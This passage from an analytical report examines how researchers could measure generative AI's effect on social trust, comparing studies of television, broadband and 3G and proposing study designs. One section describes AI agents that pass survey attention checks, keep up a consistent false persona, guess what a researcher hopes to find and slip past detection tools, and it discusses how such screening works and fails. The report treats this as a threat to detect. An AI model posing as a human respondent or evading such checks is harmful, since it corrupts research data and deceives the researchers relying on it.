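Since these influences were already present, an effect of AI should show up as a change in the rate at which trust is falling. Before generative AI existed, American trust was falling by about a quarter of a point a year. If it kept falling at that rate, we would have no particular reason to attribute the decline to AI.

Researchers might try to rule out other causes by comparing people who differ in their use of AI but are otherwise alike, including in how much they use social media. This can remove part of the effect they are looking for. If AI-made posts lower trust, they do so largely through social media, and two people who spend the same amount of time there see about as many of these posts, whether or not they use AI themselves. The comparison could then show no effect even if AI-made posts had caused the entire fall in trust.

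### Comparing more and less exposed regions

Difference-in-differences is a method for removing influences that affect everyone alike. Researchers compare the change in a group that had more exposure to something with the change in a group that had less. Here is an invented example with two regions:

| Region | Trust in 2022 | Trust in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
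| Light AI use | 36% | 34% | −2 points |

estimated effect = (35 − 40) − (34 − 36) = −3 points

The change in the region with light AI use shows how inflation, the pandemic and everything else affected trust over those four years. Subtracting it leaves 3 points that the extra AI use might explain. The first region's higher starting level of trust doesn't matter, because the method compares changes.

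The estimate is right only if trust would have changed equally in both regions without the difference in AI use, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether trust changed equally in earlier years. If trust was already falling by 3 points more every four years in the first region than in the second before 2022, AI probably didn't cause the gap. Even if past trends were parallel, later ones might not have been, because regions that use AI heavily are likely to be richer and better educated, and a rise in rents or a wave of office layoffs might affect them more.

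The method also needs large samples, because each of the four percentages has its own chance error. To detect a 3-point effect reliably, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each region in each year, or 32,000 interviews in all.

### Meeting AI without using it

This method is hard to apply to AI, mainly because people who never use AI still encounter what it produces. A retired man who has never opened a chatbot can get a call in his granddaughter's cloned voice, read AI-written reviews and see a faked video on the evening news. So there may be no unexposed group to compare with.

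The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose fakes lower everyone's trust by 4 points, wherever they live, while using AI raises a user's trust by 2 points, perhaps because it helps them check offers from strangers. Trust then falls by 2.8 points in a region where 60% of people use AI (−4 + 0.6 × 2) and by 3.6 points in one where 20% do (−4 + 0.2 × 2). Difference-in-differences would give an effect of +0.8 points, so AI would appear to have raised trust when it had lowered it in both regions.

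The arithmetic is correct, but it measures only the effect of living where more people use AI. The 4-point loss cancels out because it is the same everywhere, as the effect of inflation would.

Even the group of people who don't use AI themselves is shrinking. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* points out that generative AI is spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Researchers have therefore had less time to measure people's trust before AI reached them.

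Researchers can get around this problem by comparing groups by their exposure to AI-generated content rather than by their use of AI. For example, if some phone companies began to block calls from faked numbers a year before others, their customers would have received fewer calls from cloned voices for reasons unrelated to their own use of AI. Comparing trust between the two groups of customers would isolate one way AI could affect trust, but it couldn't capture the effect of a fake that the whole country had heard about.

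### Who adopts AI

Trust may affect who adopts AI. Someone who thinks well of strangers, for example, may be more willing to try a stranger's product. If a simple survey finds that AI users and non-users differ in how much they trust others, AI may therefore not be the cause.

AI users can be more trusting than non-users simply because trusting people are more likely to take up AI. Suppose AI has no effect on trust, a third of people trust others, and 60% of those people use AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 37.5% of users are trusting but only 28.6% of non-users are, a gap of almost 9 points. If the remaining people later took up AI, the trusting share among users would drop to 33%. Someone who surveyed only current AI users before and after would see a loss of trust, although no one's trust had changed.

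AI users and non-users also differ in education and age, both of which are related to trust. In November 2025, 78% of Americans with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, compared with 50% of those with no more than a high school education. More educated people tend to trust others more, which would make AI users look more trusting even if AI had no effect on trust. But 73% of adults under 30 used AI, compared with 50% of those aged 60 and over, and young people tend to trust others less, which would make AI users look less trusting. We can't tell in advance which bias is larger.

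Existing surveys of AI users don't show whether AI changes trust in society, because they usually ask about trust in AI. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people who used generative AI more often trusted it more. NORC takes its result to mean that trust and use reinforce each other. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if trust led to use and use had no effect on trust.

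Studies of the internet faced the same problem. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?*, point out that sociable people might get broadband to find out what is going on in town, while lonely people might get it to make up for a lack of company. They used an index of how often Germans went out, met friends, volunteered and took part in politics. People with broadband at home scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher on this index than similar people without it.

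They then compared each person's score in about 2001, when hardly anyone had broadband, with the same person's score in about 2008. This removes the influence of any trait that stays the same, such as a sociable temperament. The gap shrank by about half, which suggests that much of the original gap had come from who chose broadband. Something else that changed at the same time could still explain the rest. With AI, for instance, a man who loses his job might start using a chatbot to write applications and also become more bitter about other people.

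### What studies of earlier technologies found

The most convincing studies of television and the internet compare people whose access to the technology differed by accident, for reasons unrelated to how trusting they were.

In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) compared Javanese villages within the same district that could pick up different numbers of television channels because mountains blocked some of the signals. Each extra channel increased television and radio use by about 14 minutes a day and lowered the share of villagers who said that "people in general" can be trusted by 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 25%. The wording was close to the standard trust question, so this is a rare case where a communication technology appears to have changed generalized trust as surveys measure it.

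Java had no untouched group either, since 97% of households watched some television on an average day. Olken could still estimate the effect of more television without knowing what a village with none would be like. This works for television because its main effect is on the people who watch it, but a voice cloned with AI harms whoever answers the phone, whether or not they use AI themselves.

Trust in the government fell by the same 3.6 points per channel, and trust in people from the same village by 5.3. Trust in people from the immediate neighborhood hardly changed. But Olken measured trust only once, about ten years after private television reached most of Indonesia, so he couldn't check whether villages with good and bad reception had started out equally trusting. Outside two unusual subdistricts, the villages had been similar in many other ways, including the number of mosques and whether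 they had sports or youth groups.

He did have national data on participation in social groups from before and after private television arrived. Each new channel made people 2.4 percentage points less likely to take part in any group. That supports the idea that television weakened social ties but doesn't directly confirm the result for trust.

The lower trust did not visibly damage the one joint project that Olken could examine, a road that each village was building with public money. Where reception was better, fewer people came to the meetings that oversaw the work, but the amount of money that went missing was no higher and, if anything, slightly lower.

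#### Broadband in Britain and Germany

In Britain, by contrast, *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) found that broadband had no significant effect on answers to the standard trust question by 2008. The study followed the same people before and after broadband took off in 2005, and used the fact that internet speed over copper telephone wires drops with distance from the local exchange. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when distance made no difference to a phone call.

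By the study's estimates, living 1.8 kilometers closer to an exchange could have lowered trust by at most about 0.7 points. But the same distance raised the share of people who reported having broadband by only 0.9 points, so even a large effect on those who gained a connection would not have been detectable in the average. This is better read as a lack of evidence that broadband changed trust than as evidence that it didn't.

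Participation in organizations did decline. Overall, 28% of people belonged to a political party, trade union, volunteer group or similar body, and people 1.8 kilometers closer became 1.3 points less likely to belong to one. This drop exceeds the 0.9-point rise in broadband, so it can't have come only from people who newly got a connection. Faster speeds for people already online may explain the difference, and Geraci and colleagues warn that many people misreported what kind of connection they had. How often people met friends or talked to neighbors did not change significantly.

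Bauernschuster and colleagues found the opposite in East Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company laid advanced fiber-optic lines in areas with 11% of East German households. The lines turned out to be incompatible with the standard form of broadband, and residents of these areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband in 2008. Their scores on the index of social activity fell by 0.11 standard deviations relative to other East Germans between 2001 and 2008, which suggests that broadband had made people more active.

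If the whole gap came from the 8% who missed out, broadband must raise a person's score by well over a standard deviation. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the margin of error is very wide. The estimate does exclude a fall of more than 0.16 standard deviations, so it is safer to conclude that broadband did no great harm.

Geraci and colleagues suggest that the two countries used the internet differently. Germans were more likely to keep in touch with others and follow public affairs, while the British did more shopping and gaming. The survey data they cite fit this explanation, but two countries are too few to test it. The studies also measured different outcomes. The German index includes trips to the theater and interest in politics, and the East German comparison found no clear effect when it looked at volunteering alone. Neither study shows that broadband lowered trust, and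 the German study did not measure trust.

#### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The strongest evidence is on confidence in institutions. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) compared regions of the same country that received 3G at different times. In an average region, 39% of people gained access to 3G between 2008 and 2017, and this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

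They tested several ways in which the result could have been wrong:

- Regions that were about to get 3G might already have been losing confidence. They were not.
- Phone companies might have built first where people were turning against the government. Frequent lightning makes networks costlier to run and slows their spread, and using only the differences in coverage that lightning predicted gave the same result.
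- People might have become gloomier about everything. But confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change, and life satisfaction did not explain the result.

The fall in confidence seems to have been partly warranted. It occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and news of real corruption changed opinions more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Research on AI could similarly check whether trust falls most where fraud has risen.

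Coverage maps have also helped detect changes in related attitudes. *Mobile Internet Technology and National Identity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Choi, Laughlin and Schultz, 2023) found that access to mobile internet made Africans up to 5–7 points less likely to identify with their nation.

The table sets the four main studies side by side.

| Study | Why some people had more access | People studied | Effect on trust | Period |
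|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | Mountains blocked signals | About 4,200 in Javanese villages | −3.6 points per channel (people in general) | About 10 years after private television arrived |
| Geraci and colleagues | Distance from the telephone exchange | About 15,300 in Britain | No clear effect | First 4 years of mass broadband |
| Bauernschuster and colleagues | Incompatible fiber lines | About 3,000 in East Germany | Not measured | 7 years |
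| Guriev and colleagues | 3G arrived at different times | 840,537 in 116 countries | −2.5 points (national government) | 10 years |

Only Olken found a clear effect on trust between people. He measured it after ten years, while the British study could follow trust for only four. The results may differ because generalized trust changes slowly, or because of differences between television and broadband or between Java and Britain. Olken published his findings in 2009, 16 years after private television began to spread across Indonesia. If research on AI took as long, we would have a comparable answer in the late 2030s.

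### Designs for studying AI

No one has yet estimated how generative AI has changed trust between people in any whole population. Economists have linked surveys to the number of industrial robots in a region or industry, but mainly to study workers' happiness and health. Research on generative AI has focused on trust in AI itself.

#### Staggered availability

Companies often release AI products in some countries or languages before others, similar to how 3G spread. A convincing voice-cloning tool might work in English a year before it works in Estonian, and researchers could compare trust in the two language communities before and after the English release. This comparison would usefully measure people's exposure to AI rather than their use of it. The gap between releases would need to last, because surveys that run every two years could miss a short one.

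Such designs are also easy to get wrong. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Roodman, 2024) re-examined a well-known study that had found employment gains from the undersea cables that brought fast internet to Africa around 2010. Most of the study's results no longer held when Roodman located the survey respondents differently, corrected for a change of satellites in the data on night-time lights, and reconsidered which places counted as connected. AI has no equivalent of a cable's known landing point to help define who is exposed, so researchers would have even more freedom to choose a definition that happens to produce a result.

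#### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The decision had nothing to do with how much Italians trusted one another, so the suspension is an attractive natural experiment. Researchers could compare trust in Italy with trust in France or Spain before, during and after it.

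Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is a poor test of whether AI affects trust. Suppose a tenth of Italians were using ChatGPT, and a month without it raised their trust by 2 points. National trust would rise by 0.2 points, and detecting that reliably would take about 1.6 million interviews before the suspension and another 1.6 million during it, in both Italy and a comparison country. Some users could also get round the block, and Italians could still see AI-made content from elsewhere. The suspension is better suited to studying everyday uses of ChatGPT, such as writing code, than to studying an attitude that may take years to change.

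#### Randomized access

Experimenters could prevent differences between people who do and don't choose to adopt AI from biasing the results by assigning access at random. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) showed that randomizing within a standing national panel is practical by assigning 1,491 Americans to read news about AI or about other developments. However, it measured trust in AI, and reading an article is a much smaller change than using a chatbot for a year.

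A fuller experiment might give a random half of a panel a free AI subscription and training, then ask everyone the standard trust question a year later. Many people in the other half would use AI anyway. If the offer raised use by 20 percentage points, and each new user became 5 points less trusting, the two halves would differ by only 1 point. Detecting that from a single round of answers would take about 35,000 people in each half. Paying regular users to stop for several months could create a larger contrast. Researchers have run similar experiments on social media. Geraci and colleagues cite one by Allcott and colleagues, in which using Facebook crowded out face-to-face socializing.

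Randomizing individuals would still miss the effects of AI on people who don't use it. If a chatbot makes its users ruder to their neighbors, the neighbors' trust may suffer even if they are in the control group. Randomizing whole schools, workplaces or villages would capture some of this, because users and the people around them would then be in the same group. But cloned voices can affect trust across a whole country, and no experiment could keep half of it unexposed for comparison.

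#### Household panels

Long-running household panels are probably the best option for estimating effects in a whole population, because they already include answers people gave before generative AI. The German panel that Bauernschuster and colleagues used also records each household's exact location, which let them match people to the telephone company's maps of its lines.

Researchers studying AI would need an equivalent outside record. They could link panel members to the share of tasks in their occupation that AI can do, the date their employer introduced AI, or the rate of reported fraud in their area. The first two measure exposure at work, and the third partly measures exposure among people who never use AI. With each measure, something other than AI could also explain a change in trust. For example, office workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI are also more likely to work from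 home, and so meet fewer people.

A panel survey is useful only if it continues to include questions about trust. Geraci and colleagues could follow participation in organizations until 2017, but trust only until 2008, because the later data did not include it. So they have no estimate for trust in the years when most British adults joined social media.

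## AI-written answers in surveys and online experiments

The methods for linking a change in trust to AI all assume that people wrote the answers. AI can now fill in questionnaires, so measured trust could change because AI has changed what people think of one another or because AI wrote some of the answers. Both effects would grow as AI spreads, so researchers could not tell them apart by their timing.

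Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways in which AI can get into survey data:

- **Assistance:** a person takes the survey but asks a chatbot for help with some of the answers.
- **An agent with a link:** a person gives a survey link to an agent, meaning an AI program that can operate a web browser, and the agent completes the survey.
- **An agent inside a panel:** an agent works unaided in a managed panel, which is a pool of registered members whom a company invites to surveys. It has to keep up a believable account over many surveys while the company looks for suspicious patterns.

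A respondent who uses a chatbot to polish a written comment may still answer the trust question without its help. An AI agent that completes the survey replaces all of the person's answers, and agents in a survey panel could submit answers under many names.

### How common AI-written answers are

In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless respondents. According to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the AI respondent kept up a consistent character and could guess what a researcher hoped to find, then supply data to confirm it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

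Westwood's paper led to an exchange in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the question from surveys to experiments in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied that contamination was already "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. They projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

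Rothschild and colleagues objected that Westwood had shown only that an agent could complete a survey, not that agents could remain undetected in a real panel. They also argued that the audit probably overstated the problem because it seemed to skip routine quality controls. They added that nobody could check the work because Westwood had withheld his code and the audit did not include its questionnaire. The journal rejected their rebuttal in May 2026, and they posted it unchanged. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

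Their first objection is sound. To test how often agents take part in practice, Prolific funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by its researcher Andrew Gordon. Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Gordon suspects that the 16% came from older scripted bots rather than modern AI, because the flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

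Westwood noted Prolific's financial stake in the result and objected that outsiders cannot check the detection tool, because the company has not released it to them. In a trial, the tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and 124 completed by people. That result is good, but it doesn't show how often the tool would miss an agent designed to avoid it. Each side has asked readers to accept evidence they cannot fully check.

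Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested their detection methods on 211 people who took the survey in person, which showed how often real people fail. Only 2.4% failed any of the five best tests, compared with 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. With 200 respondents, Prolific's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. The team published its data and materials.

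An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but running it cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Such costs may not protect surveys for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, but all nine failed at least one check.

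The best evidence on AI assistance comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. About two-thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the period.

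About half of the affected submissions used AI help for a closed answer, such as a choice or a rating. That is roughly 0.5% of all submissions, and the rate for any single question, such as the standard trust question, is probably lower. The true rate may be higher because Sehgal and colleagues could not see the use of other AI services, which most of the workers also used. But everyone they studied used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the rate among all Prolific workers may be lower.

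People are more tempted to use AI when a task asks for writing. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, but people have little reason to copy text or use AI when a question has two possible answers.

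### How a few false answers can hide a change

Suppose 34% of people truly say that most people can be trusted, but agents supply 5% of the answers and choose "trust" 80% of the time. The survey then gives:

measured trust = 0.95 × 34% + 0.05 × 80% = 36.3%

The result is 2.3 points too high. If the previous survey had no agents and found 34%, true trust could since have fallen to 31.6% and the new survey would still show 34%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because agents would supply 5% of its answers too. NORC likewise warns that fraud behaves like bias and doesn't simply add error.

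In general, the error depends on how many answers come from agents and how much those answers differ from people's:

error = share of answers from agents × (agents' trusting share − people's trusting share)

Westwood and Frederick's projection implies a similar gap. If AI assistance in 4.4% of responses raised a result by 2.3 points, the assisted answers would have to be about 52 points higher than the others on average, compared with 46 in the example. A gap that large is possible on some questions, but nobody has shown that it occurs on questions about trust.

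Agents could also create a false decline. If they chose "trust" only 20% of the time, the survey would show 33.3% instead of 34%. Agents distort a trend less when their share of answers and their behavior stay constant. If they supplied 5% of answers in both years, a true fall of 2 points would then appear as 1.9. But both their share and their behavior can change whenever a company releases a new model.

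Leib Litman, cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that people who answer dishonestly or carelessly for money remain a larger problem than bots. His team showed pictures of objects such as an eggplant to Mechanical Turk respondents with a record of poor answers, and 96% used the Indian English names, which suggests that they were people in India rather than programs.

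Careless respondents tend to pick answers near the top of a list, and the standard trust question puts the trusting answer first, so they may already inflate measured trust in some online surveys. Suppose 5% of respondents are careless and choose "trust" 80% of the time, while the rest choose it 34% of the time. If the careless respondents started using AI agents that imitate the rest of the population, measured trust would fall from 36.3% to 34%. The new figure would be more accurate, but the decline would not reflect a real loss of trust.

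Zhang and colleagues found that suspect answers distorted the results when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the respondents who had failed the AI tests lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question was about AI itself, so the effect on a question about trust in other people could be much smaller.

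### Which surveys are most exposed

The risk depends mainly on how a survey recruits people. Anyone can join an open online panel, often under several names. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling describes a hypothetical cheater who runs five accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, so a cheater could earn only about $22 a month. Nobody can enroll a thousand AI agents in such a panel, though members can still ask a chatbot for help.

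| Type of survey | Who can take part | Main risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open online panel | Anyone who signs up | Agents with many accounts, and members who use chatbots |
| Address-recruited panel | People invited at random | Individual members who use chatbots or agents |
| In-person interview | People visited by an interviewer | Very little, since the interviewer sees who is answering |

Pew and NORC both run address-recruited panels, so they have an interest in recommending them. But there is evidence that these panels have fewer bogus respondents. In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of people in open online samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many about rare characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% in address-recruited panels.

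The main surveys that track trust differ in how exposed they are to AI-written answers. The General Social Survey uses a random sample and still interviews some people in person, so AI agents could not enter it in large numbers. The European Social Survey also uses random samples, but it will lose the protection of having an interviewer present when it ends face-to-face interviews. The OECD Trust Survey is probably more exposed because it relies mostly on online quota samples.

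### Trust games played online

Many experiments on trust and cooperation, including several on AI partners, recruit people online. An AI agent that took a participant's place in a trust game would distort the amount sent, the share returned, or both. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared language models with people in a one-round trust game. The models sent about as much as people did, but they returned 23% to 32%, while people returned 17%.

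If a tenth of receivers were agents that returned 28%, the average share returned would rise from 17% to 18.1%. Human receivers would look more trustworthy than they were, and senders' trust would look better warranted. Newer models may play differently from these older ones, so researchers can't subtract a fixed correction.

In games, an AI agent can also contaminate the data from the people it plays with. If 5% of players are agents, about 10% of randomly matched pairs contain at least one, as do 19% of groups of four. Over several rounds, their human partners would react to the agents' moves, so deleting the agents' decisions afterwards would not recover how those people would have played with other humans.

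In experiments that compare human with AI partners, the two conditions also become more alike if some of the supposed humans are really AI agents. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A large experiment can tolerate that loss, but it could make a small one's result non-significant. Games played in a laboratory or in front of an interviewer largely avoid these problems.

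### Keeping a usable series

The best protection is to keep asking the trust question of a random sample, with some interviews in person in every wave. The in-person answers would form a small series that AI could hardly contaminate. They would be less useful for detecting AI in the web answers, because with 1,000 people in each group in each wave, the gap between web and in-person trust would have to change by about 8 points to be reliably detectable. Agents that behaved as in the worked example would have to supply about 18% of the web answers to change the gap that much. For open online panels, the survey company SSRS describes using a parallel random sample to help find bad data.

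Screening helps, but it can remove genuine respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on a Pew survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. Before screening, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Trap questions, such as whether someone had visited the International Space Station, reduced this to 1%, and an automated service reduced it to 2%. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised it to 12%, because it removed many genuine people who had declined to give their details. Trap questions mainly catch careless people, so they may do little against a capable AI agent.

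Westwood favors checking that each respondent is a real person, and Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology already exists. In a survey about trust, however, requiring identification could bias the result. Only 49% of people in Mercer's survey agreed to give their name and address. If 60% of trusting people agreed but only 44% of everyone else did, a population in which 34% trust others would produce a sample in which 41% do. Panels recruited by address reduce this problem because the organizers already know which household they invited.

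Researchers who rely on open panels need several tests, because no single test catches every AI agent. The tests should cover closed questions. Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's detector for AI assistance screens only open-ended questions. They also recommend judging workers by their record across many studies, because a small number of people account for most of the assistance. Payment rules currently deter almost nobody. In the 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record, researchers paid every worker who had used it.

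Zhang and colleagues advise changing the tests regularly so that cheats can't prepare for them. But a new test excludes different people, which could itself change the measured level of trust. Survey organizations could run the old and new tests together for one wave and publish the results with and without the flagged answers. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) adds that researchers should write down their exclusion rules in advance, and that strict screening can shut out genuine respondents with poor internet connections or little experience online.

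*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also calls for sensitivity analyses, which researchers can use to calculate how far the remaining false answers could shift a result. If true trust is 34% and AI supplies 1% of the answers, the measured figure must lie between 33.7% and 34.7%, whatever answers the AI gives. At 5%, the range is 32.3% to 37.3%. If researchers could show that AI had supplied no more than 1% of the answers in either year, a measured fall of three points would be far too large for contamination to explain.

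## Which indicators could give early warning

The main surveys can take two years or more to show even a large fall in trust. An early-warning indicator is a data series that changes before a slower measure does, just as factory orders can drop before layoffs begin. People leave daily records of how they deal with strangers, such as whether they answer a call, accept an offer of help or believe a job application. Some of these records changed within months of ChatGPT's release.

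A useful indicator of AI's effect on trust should pass five tests:

- It moves before the slower measure. Researchers can check this only against past falls in trust, and nobody has yet measured one that AI caused.
- It responds to AI more than to other causes. Sales of door locks may rise with distrust, but they also rise with burglary and house-building.
- Its direction has a clear meaning. If more people check who is calling them, they may have lost trust, or checking may have become easier.
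- It is frequent. An annual figure gives little advance warning of a survey that runs every two years.
- It is hard to game. A company that sells fraud protection could report more threats simply by loosening its definition of a threat.

### Signals of a sudden transition

Some researchers have looked for warning signs in the fluctuations of a series. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A simple model describes how far a system is from its usual level, *y*, at each reading:

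next *y* = *a* × current *y* + random shock

Here *a* is the autocorrelation, the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading. Slower recovery brings *a* closer to 1. It also makes the series more variable, because old shocks linger while new ones arrive:

variance of *y* = variance of the shocks/(1 − *a*²)

In a simulated fishery-like population, the autocorrelation was 0.76 far from collapse and 0.90 close to it. With those values in the simple model, a population far from collapse would retain 25% of a shock after five readings, and one near collapse would retain 59%. The variance would also be more than twice as high near collapse.

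These signals have appeared in real systems. Autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. In an experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

Trust surveys have far too few readings for this method. The General Social Survey has a few dozen since 1972. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − *a*²)/*n*), where *a* is the autocorrelation and *n* is the number of readings. With 15 readings from a safe period and 15 from a dangerous one, the autocorrelation would have to rise by about 0.57 for researchers to detect the change reliably. In the simulated population it rose by 0.14. Detecting that would take about 245 readings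 in each period, which is nearly a thousand years of surveys if one is run every two years. The rise in variance would take even more readings to detect.

Sampling error makes changes in autocorrelation even harder to detect. Suppose true trust typically strays about one point from its trend, and a survey of 600 people adds a chance error of about 1.9 points. An autocorrelation of 0.76 would then appear as 0.16 in the survey data, and one of 0.90 as 0.19.

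Even a perfect data series might give no warning. Scheffer and colleagues note that a sudden outside shock can change a system without any slowing beforehand, and a national scandal over AI fraud could be such a shock. No one has established that trust has a tipping point, and trust in the United States has mostly declined slowly.

Measuring recovery is still useful. If trust in unknown callers took a week to recover from one fraud scandal and two months to recover from a similar one a year later, the slowdown would be worth investigating. Detecting it would require surveying people about this trust every week.

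### Questions on public forums

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer strangers' questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites where ChatGPT was harder to use or less capable. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, and two were about mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

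Stack Overflow had already been shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Weekly posts then fell by another 20,000 in half a year. New questions have since almost stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) compares that month's total with a peak of 207,204 in March 2014.

The count is available frequently and responded quickly to AI, but a fall doesn't necessarily mean less trust or cooperation, because a programmer who asks a chatbot may simply want a faster answer. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found changes that fit this explanation. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%, presumably because chatbots took over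 the easy questions first. The paper also notes that there was no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company and discussion.

Advanced questions increased only as a share of a much smaller total. The whole site received about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. If Python questions declined at the same rate, the number of advanced ones fell by about 70%. Programmers may have needed one another less even for hard problems, or they may have left because the site no longer had enough people to answer their questions. Complaints about hostile moderation also predate ChatGPT.

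*Coding Alone?*, a study of users of the code-hosting site GitHub, found that how much people produce is now less closely linked to how much they take part in public exchanges. Contacts with new people and across community boundaries declined less than other exchanges. If wariness of strangers were the main cause, we would expect those contacts to have declined most.

These counts are therefore better measures of how far AI has replaced human contact than of trust. The share of questions that get an answer, compared among questions of similar difficulty, would be a better sign of willingness to help strangers.

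### Open-source projects and outside help

Anyone can read, reuse and offer to improve open-source software. Outsiders report faults or propose changes, called pull requests, and a project's maintainers decide what to accept, so maintainers have to judge strangers' work every day.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, illustrates how an indicator can mislead. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. It confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but fewer than 5% from 2025, according to Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* ("Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era"). Poor AI-generated reports had surged, so maintainers had to read many more reports to find each real flaw. They ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

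Tracking closures of public submission channels would have given a clear warning, but by April the curl project was again confirming 15% to 16% of security reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). Almost everyone sending reports still used AI, but most of the reports were now very good.

Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the number that curl could not confirm had also risen, to about 169 for every 95 or more in 2025. Many of the unconfirmed reports still identified ordinary bugs. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said report quality was higher than ever and the pressure on the team was unprecedented. A project in this position might turn outsiders away because it is overwhelmed, even though the average outsider has become more reliable.

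New rules on AI are hard to interpret for the same reason. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies from popular open-source projects and organizations. Only 14.9% forbade AI in code contributions, and 83.3% permitted or encouraged it, usually with conditions. Of the 92 dedicated policy files they tracked, 84 dated from 2026. A count of new policies would have risen sharply, although most of them allowed AI use.

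Maintainers give several reasons for their limits:

- They want to protect their time. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that a contributor may get the credit while the maintainer gets the work.
- They want someone to be accountable for the code. Robles (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found this aim in projects' policies, along with keeping a path open for newcomers to learn.
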